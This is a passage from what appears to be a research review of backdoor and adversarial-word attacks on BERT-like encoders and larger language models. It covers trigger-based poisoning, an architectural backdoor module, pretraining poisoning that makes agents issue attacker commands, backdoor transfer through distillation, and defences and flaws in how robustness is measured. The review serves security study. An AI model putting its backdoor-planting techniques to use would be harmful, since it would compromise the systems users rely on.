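With this term, the success rate of a rare-word trigger with correct labels rose from 21.8% to 100% for BERT and from 16.6% to 100% for DistilBERT. The attack assumes that the attacker controls the training process, which is a much stronger assumption than that they can supply some of the data. The result shows that the models could learn the trigger from so little poisoned data, but that ordinary fine-tuning usually didn't teach it to them.

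### A backdoor that nobody trains

In *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, Miah and Bi (2024) put the backdoor in the program that runs the model instead of in its training data. An added module checks the input for chosen words, such as "Mike". When it finds them, it adds large random numbers to the final vectors from which the classifier predicts a label. The prediction becomes close to a random guess, so the attacker can cause errors but can't choose the label.

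The damage is measured by dividing accuracy on ordinary texts by accuracy on triggered ones. The average ratio was 3.81 for BERT and 4.25 for DistilBERT, which might suggest that DistilBERT is more vulnerable.

| Dataset | BERT: ordinary → triggered accuracy | Ratio | DistilBERT: ordinary → triggered accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 92.6% → 23.6% | 3.93 | 92.3% → 22.0% | 4.24 |
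| AG's News | 92.8% → 34.1% | 2.71 | 93.1% → 34.4% | 2.70 |
| Financial News | 86.2% → 9.3% | 9.22 | 85.3% → 7.6% | 11.21 |
| SST-2 | 94.0% → 54.4% | 1.72 | 93.1% → 57.6% | 1.61 |
| IMDB | 90.9% → 60.9% | 1.49 | 90.3% → 60.2% | 1.49 |

Most of the gap comes from Financial News, which has the most labels of the five datasets. Triggered accuracy is very low there because a random guess among many labels is rarely right, and dividing by such a small number exaggerates small differences. The two models' triggered accuracy on that dataset differed by only 1.7 points. Without Financial News, the average ratios are 2.46 for BERT and 2.51 for DistilBERT.

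The experiment also doesn't measure how easily either model learns a trigger, because neither model learns one. The module recognises the trigger words by itself, and it remains after retraining because new weights don't remove it. The practical risk is that someone downloads a model together with code they haven't inspected.

### Poison and model size in 2026

Two recent studies vary model size over a much wider range. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (*MetaBackdoor*, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Their trigger is input length, so the model gives the attacker's chosen label once a text reaches a certain number of tokens, and the attacker adds no unusual words. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time at every size.

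*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that model size strongly affected the attack's success. The researchers trained Qwen3 models from scratch with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the attack succeeded for two triggers, one found in ordinary file paths and the other a rare string of characters.

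| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Allowing 32 attempts makes these rates much higher than they would be for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance $q$ of success, the rate would be $1 - (1-q)^{32}$. A rate of 92.7% then corresponds to a $q$ of about 8%, and 13.1% to about 0.4%. The larger model is still far easier to attack. The larger models didn't receive more poisoned data, since every model trained on the same total amount of data.

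The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Wen and colleagues tested the models directly after fine-tuning on poisoned data, and the rates near 100% leave no room for a difference between sizes. Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted early survives a lot of clean training. They suggest that larger models retain a rare association better, but didn't test that explanation separately.

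Neither study includes a model as small as BERT. An attacker who poisons a fine-tuning dataset for BERT, ALBERT or DistilBERT is in much the same position as the attacker in the Gemma experiment, because the fine-tuned model usually goes into use without further training. The trend in the Qwen3 results is more relevant to someone who fine-tunes a pretrained encoder that an attacker has already poisoned. If the trend holds for smaller models, such an encoder might lose the backdoor more easily, but the trend was seen between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and may not continue down to DistilBERT's 66 million.

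### From teacher to student

Distillation could pass a backdoor from the teacher model to the student. But if the distillation texts don't contain the trigger, matching the teacher's outputs on them doesn't directly teach the student how to respond to it. A backdoor that depends on a rare word should therefore often disappear if the student starts from clean weights and the user distils on clean data.

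*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) supports this for language models. Existing backdoors didn't transfer reliably when students learned to match their teachers' outputs. The paper's own triggers, designed to survive distillation, succeeded up to about 60% of the time on student models.

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) also optimises its triggers for transfer, and its teacher models include BERT-large. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against the BERT-large teacher, and students acquired the backdoor even when users distilled them on clean data. Transfer was weaker on AG's News. Together, the two papers suggest that distillation does not reliably remove a backdoor if the attacker planned for it, but may otherwise remove one by accident.

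Most DistilBERT classifiers don't face this risk. The usual DistilBERT is distilled before fine-tuning, so it can't inherit a backdoor from someone's BERT sentiment classifier. The risk applies to student models distilled from a fine-tuned classifier of unknown origin.

### Distillation as a repair

One defence against backdoors is to remove the trigger from each input. Lyu and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. It reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger planted with wrongly labelled examples from 99.9% to 14.3%, but a fixed-sentence trigger still succeeded 98.8% of the time. Another defence is to repair the model. This is difficult because clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may leave the model's response to it unchanged.

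Ding, Niu and Yi (2025), in *MBTSAD*, propose repairing a backdoored BERT in two steps, using 20% of the clean training data. They first retrain a copy of the model on texts with randomly split words, such as "a st irring, fu nny" for "a stirring, funny". They then use this copy as a teacher to train the original backdoored model.

The student learns to match the teacher's internal vectors and attention, and also trains on the correct labels. For attention, Ding and colleagues square the weights of all the heads in a layer, add them up, and compare the scaled results:

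$$\mathcal{L}_a = \sum_n \left\| \frac{E(a_T^n)}{\|E(a_T^n)\|} - \frac{E(a_S^n)}{\|E(a_S^n)\|} \right\|, \qquad E(a^n) = \sum_j |a^{n,j}|^2$$

Here $a^{n,j}$ is the attention matrix of head $j$ in layer $n$, and the subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student. Squaring emphasises strong connections, since weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01. A backdoor that works by concentrating attention on one word is a natural target for this loss, although the texts used for the repair don't contain the trigger.

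The table shows backdoor success rates on SST-2, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in percent. The three attacks are BadNets, which poisons the data with rare words; LWP, which alters the lower layers; and EP, which changes the vector of a single word.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning on clean data | Retraining on split words | Retraining plus distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.88 (91.32) | 65.02 (91.82) | 33.38 (90.45) | 9.65 (90.17) |
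| LWP | 94.41 (90.66) | 93.43 (91.43) | 25.98 (90.74) | 15.90 (90.72) |
| EP | 95.17 (91.21) | 93.78 (91.56) | 38.38 (90.88) | 12.83 (89.07) |

Fine-tuning on clean data hardly affected two of the three backdoors. On IMDB, the full repair reduced the attack success rates from 90–99% to 10–17%. The remaining rates are close to the model's error rate of roughly 10% on ordinary texts, so most of these "successes" may be ordinary errors.

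Retraining on split words accounted for much of the reduction in attack success, and distillation more than halved the remaining success rate for BadNets and EP. Training the student on the correct labels alone left success rates of 47% to 54%, so the comparison of attention and internal vectors is important. Against BadNets, EDA worked better than word splitting, reducing the success rate to 27.19% compared with 33.38%. This contradicts Ding and colleagues' statement that word splitting was the best of five ways to alter the texts against all three attacks.

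Methods that mix in weights from the original pretrained BERT did about as well on SST-2, leaving attack success rates of 11% to 16%, with slightly lower clean accuracy. The new repair is meant for cases where those weights aren't available, such as when the model is a student distilled from someone else's classifier. Ding and colleagues tested it only on BERT and only against single-word triggers. They also chose the weights of the loss terms separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know which attack was used couldn't do.

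## Whether a successful attack shows a weak model

A published attack success rate relies on two assumptions. The first is that an altered text that passes the attack's automatic filters should still have its original label. The second is that an attack fails because the model is robust to it, not because the search missed a change that would have worked. Researchers have tested both assumptions on BERT and similar encoders and found that they are often false.

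### What people think of the new words

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT on AG's News and on short Yelp reviews, then ran four attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset. They took 100 word substitutions from each attack and asked ten crowdworkers whether replacing the original word with the substitute preserves the meaning of a sentence. They showed another 100 substitutions per attack to five workers each, this time in an 11-word window of context. The workers gave 6,000 judgements in total, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

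| Attack | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp | Average rating in context | Substitutions rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree", so the workers rejected most substitutions from every attack. BAE had the lowest ratings even though it has the strictest filter on sentence similarity. Like BERT-Attack, it uses BERT's word predictions, which fit the sentence but often change its meaning.

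Crowdworkers can be careless. In a trial run, many of them agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a warning and some test pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. Hauser and colleagues also suggest that papers that introduce attacks report better ratings because a worker who compares two long documents that differ by a few words will probably call them similar without looking for the changes.

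### From single words to whole texts

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it is acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable substitutions and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is about 0.24, so a text is valid 24% of the time with one changed word, 5.8% with two, and 1.4% with three. Most successful attacks change more than two words, so about 4% of them are valid overall. The share is about 1% for BAE and in between for the other two attacks. These figures are the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

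The formula treats substitutions in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of valid texts too high, partly because readers probably become stricter as the changes add up. But acceptable substitutions may also cluster, since some texts contain many words with close synonyms, which would make the estimate too low. If every altered text had three changed words, all acceptable in 24% of the texts and all unacceptable in the rest, the share of acceptable substitutions would still be 24%, but 24% of the texts would be valid instead of 1.4%. The true figure for TextFooler could therefore be well above 4%, although even in this extreme case about three-quarters of the texts would be invalid.

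### A changed meaning and an unchanged label

An altered text can change in meaning while its correct label stays the same. If an attacker replaces "win" with "draw" in a football report, the reported result changes but the topic is still sport, so a classifier that now labels it "business" is wrong. The workers judged meaning and never labelled the altered texts, so the 96% to 99% figure doesn't measure how often the correct label changed. It probably changed less often than the meaning did, especially for topics. A small change of meaning is more likely to change the correct label for sentiment, because a word like "delicious" may be the main evidence for it.

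A direct test would be to have people label the altered texts without seeing the originals. Annotators in the Kallima study did something similar for a few poisoned training sentences and mostly accepted the labels, but making a training example harder to classify is a weaker requirement than fooling a trained classifier.

The new words are also much rarer than those they replace. In the AG's News training set, the median number of occurrences was 736 for the words TextFooler removed and 18 for the words it inserted. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. A classifier has little chance to learn words this rare. Whether the resulting errors matter depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter may not mind awkward prose as long as the victim understands it. A study of how BERT copes with ordinary synonyms, however, should exclude such texts.

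### Stricter filters and noisier training

Because TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version, the text can drift from the original. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, keeping the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Requiring closer synonyms and slightly higher sentence similarity lowered it to 7.5% on AG's News and 11.1% on Yelp.

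They then trained BERT on extra copies of its training texts in which random near-synonyms replaced up to 40% of the words. This data augmentation reduced the success rate of the original TextFooler to 52.4% on AG's News and 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Training took five and a half hours on AG's News, compared with 160 hours for a form of adversarial training that generates attacks as it goes.

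A second step makes eight versions of each text before classification, randomly replacing 40% of the words other than stop words in each, and then adds up the classifier's scores for the eight versions. With both steps, TextFooler's success rate was 3.9% on AG's News and 4.4% on Yelp, and clean accuracy was less than a point below ordinary BERT's.

These last figures don't measure resistance to an attacker who can query the whole system. Hauser and colleagues created the adversarial texts against the classifier alone and applied the second step afterwards, a limitation they acknowledge. Such texts are often only just past the decision boundary, so almost any change can push them back. Masking 5% of the tokens at random restored the correct label for about 60% of them. An attacker who queried the full system could keep searching for a text that is still misclassified after the averaging, though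 the random replacements would make that search harder.

### Rare failures and determined searches

Even when every substitution is acceptable, an attack success rate doesn't show how common the substitutions that fool the model are. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) allowed each word at most five replacements and studied the whole set of texts these replacements could produce. Their attack fooled BERT on 89.9% of the IMDB reviews it had classified correctly, changing an average of 4.5 words in reviews that averaged 215 words.

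They also estimated what happens when the replacements are random. For a given text, let

$$PR = \frac{\text{number of altered versions that keep the correct label}}{\text{number of altered versions}}$$

where up to a quarter of the words may change. Nobody can check every version. A 40-word text with ten words changed and five choices for each has more than $8 \times 10^{15}$. Yang and colleagues therefore drew random versions and used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true one. To keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples must satisfy

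$$N > \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

They chose an error of 0.025 and a confidence of 99.5%, so $\delta$ is 0.005. The formula then gives $\frac{1}{2 \times 0.025^2} \times \ln 400 \approx 800 \times 5.99$, or 4,793 samples, and they used 5,000 per text. The formula doesn't include the number of possible versions, so a long review needs no more samples than a short one. Halving the error would require four times as many samples.

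BERT's estimated $PR$ was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the IMDB reviews. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are nearly everywhere but are a very small proportion of the possible texts. The result is weaker than their conclusion, because a $PR$ above 0.9 still allows up to a tenth of the random versions to fail.

A text can have a very high score and still be easy to attack. If all 5,000 samples of the 40-word text kept the correct label, one could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of its versions fail. But 0.06% of $8 \times 10^{15}$ is about 5 trillion texts that could still fail, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also use the model's probabilities to see which changes are working, instead of searching at random. $PR$ measures average-case robustness, which is relevant to people who happen to choose unusual words, rather than worst-case robustness, which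 is relevant when someone is trying to cause an error.

Yang and colleagues measured the worst case exactly for small numbers of changes by testing every allowed combination. A 20-word text with five possible replacements per word has 100 versions with one change, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three, so the method soon becomes slow. With BERT, certifying one IMDB review against three changes took almost two hours on average. The table shows the percentage of about 200 texts per dataset on which no combination of up to the given number of changes fooled the model. BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions.

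| Dataset and model | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BiLSTM | 64.0 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| MR, BERT | 80.0 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 32.5 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.4 | 68.0 | 54.5 | – |
| IMDB, BERT | 87.3 | 74.1 | 61.5 | – |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 43.1 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| SNLI, BERT | 28.6 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

These certificates apply only to the listed synonyms, but within that list they don't depend on how good an attack is. On SNLI, BERT is clearly weaker than the older network, and all three attacks that Yang and colleagues ran also fooled it more often. Yet BERT had better average-case scores than the older network on all three datasets, including SNLI.

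### Confidence scores that mislead the search

Attacks like TextFooler rely on small changes in the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the raw score for "positive" is 4 higher than the score for "negative", so the probability of "positive" is 98.2%. If deleting a word reduces the gap to 3, the probability falls to 95.3% and the attacker learns that the word matters. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 0.01 before computing the probabilities increases the gaps to 400 and 300, and at ordinary computer precision both probabilities round to exactly 1. The predicted labels don't change, but the attacker can no longer see which word matters.

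In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, overconfident on film-review sentences. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although it made the same predictions as before. They then adjusted the temperature of a copy to give sensible probabilities on ordinary labelled texts, and used that copy to search for adversarial texts. When they tested the overconfident model on the results, its accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

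Some training methods produce the same effect by accident. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler before and after recalibration. Gradient normalisation, which rescales the training updates, caused the overconfidence in the last three rows.

| Model | Ordinary attack | Attack after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence raised on purpose | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% |
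| DDi, an adversarial training method | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD, another such method, with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Raina and colleagues report the same general trends for BERT and RoBERTa. Their recalibration needs the model's raw scores, which researchers testing their own model always have but an outside attacker may not. Recalibration may not explain why the quantized BERT is unusually robust, because a new temperature can't restore distinctions that rounding has removed.

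### Defended BERT models in 2025

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared eight defences on BERT and other encoders. They avoided several common problems by attacking entire test sets instead of samples, using the same attack software throughout, and reporting clean accuracy alongside after-attack accuracy. The table gives some of their results for BERT, in percent. TextBugger, a 2018 attack, misspells words as well as replacing them.

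| Defence | SST-2: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | MR: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 85.6 | 3.9 | 22.8 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 85.9 | 12.9 | 35.5 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 | 15.5 | 39.4 | 85.8 | 11.1 | 33.8 |
| TTSO | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 | 86.0 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 86.0 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

TTSO, from Raina and colleagues, trains the model at a high temperature, here 10. Wang and Lin's variant, TTSO++, raises the temperature when the model is uncertain. With two labels and their settings, the temperature can rise only from 10 to about 10.35, so the small advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO may be variation between training runs.

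Much of the large gain from TTSO could be an illusion caused by running the model at a lower temperature than it was trained at. A model trained at a temperature of 10 needs a gap of about 40 between its raw scores to reach the 98% probability that normally takes a gap of 4. If the finished model then runs at a temperature of 1, a gap of 40 gives a probability that rounds to 1, and the attacker again can't tell which changes to the text are helping. Raina and colleagues recalibrated for this reason, and found that high-temperature training raised DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, a gain of 8 points. Wang and Lin report a 38-point gain for TTSO, from 9.9% to 47.8%, with the same type of model, dataset and attack. They describe running the attacks with default settings and don't mention recalibration. The two studies also used different temperatures and training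 details, which could account for some of the difference.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports a much larger improvement. On 500 IMDB reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% for ordinary BERT and 90.6% for BERT with the paper's defence. Both models had a clean accuracy of 92.1%. If these figures cover the same reviews, the attack overturned fewer than 2% of the defended model's correct answers.

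Their method limits how sharply a network's outputs can respond to its inputs. A *growth bound matrix* $M$ contains an upper limit $M_{ij}$ on the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. If the inputs change by amounts $\delta_j$, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Training adds the sum of the entries in $M$ to the loss, so the network learns to classify the texts while keeping these limits small. If the limits are small enough, no allowed change to the input can alter the label.

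Bouri and Saoud use a frozen BERT to turn words into vectors and train a smaller network on top, so the model they defend isn't a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Their bound for the recurrent version covers only the last step in each direction, and it doesn't cover BERT, where changing one word changes the vectors of all the others. So it doesn't guarantee that a reworded review keeps its label. They also claim 84.3% "certified" accuracy on IMDB, but their results list the same number as accuracy under PSO, an ordinary attack that can miss adversarial examples.

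The 90.6% is thus an attack result, and Bouri and Saoud report no test with recalibrated probabilities. They argue that lower sensitivity makes it hard for attacks to find effective changes. There could be fewer such changes, or they could only be harder to find, and the reported experiments don't show which. The same defence on S4, a different type of network, gave an accuracy of only 52.6% under TextFooler.

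### When a flawed attack still ranks models correctly

A flaw that affects two models equally doesn't change which one does better, but it can make the difference between them meaningless. Suppose an attack fools model A on 900 of 1,000 texts and model B on 700, and people would give the original label to only a tenth of the altered texts for each model. The valid successes are then 90 and 70. Model B still does better, but the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 2, which could easily be chance.

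The flaw may also affect the models unequally. In the 2021 RoSearch experiment, TextFooler changed 19.3% of the words to fool BERT and 14.7% to fool its six-layer student PKD. In a 20-word sentence, that is about four words for BERT and three for PKD. If each substitution had an independent 24% chance of being acceptable, about 0.3% of the altered texts would be valid for BERT and 1.4% for PKD. Excluding invalid texts would then strengthen the conclusion that BERT is harder to fool.

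Misleading confidence can make a less robust model rank above a more robust one. Under TextFooler, Raina and colleagues' artificially overconfident DeBERTa scored 54.4%, compared with 22.4% for a copy trained on adversarial examples. After recalibration, the overconfident model's score fell to 17.8%, while the adversarially trained model's stayed at 22.4%. A comparison of BERT with its compressed versions could have the same problem if the training methods left them with different levels of confidence.

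To check a ranking of two models, researchers could recalibrate both, attack each one directly, and test each on the texts that fooled the other. People who haven't seen the originals could then label a random sample of the texts that fooled each model, which would show whether the attack changed the correct label more often for one model than the other. About 200 texts per model would be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the correct label stays the same. Detecting a difference of 2 points, about the size of the gap between BERT and DistilBERT under TextFooler on MNLI, would take roughly 5,000 texts per model.
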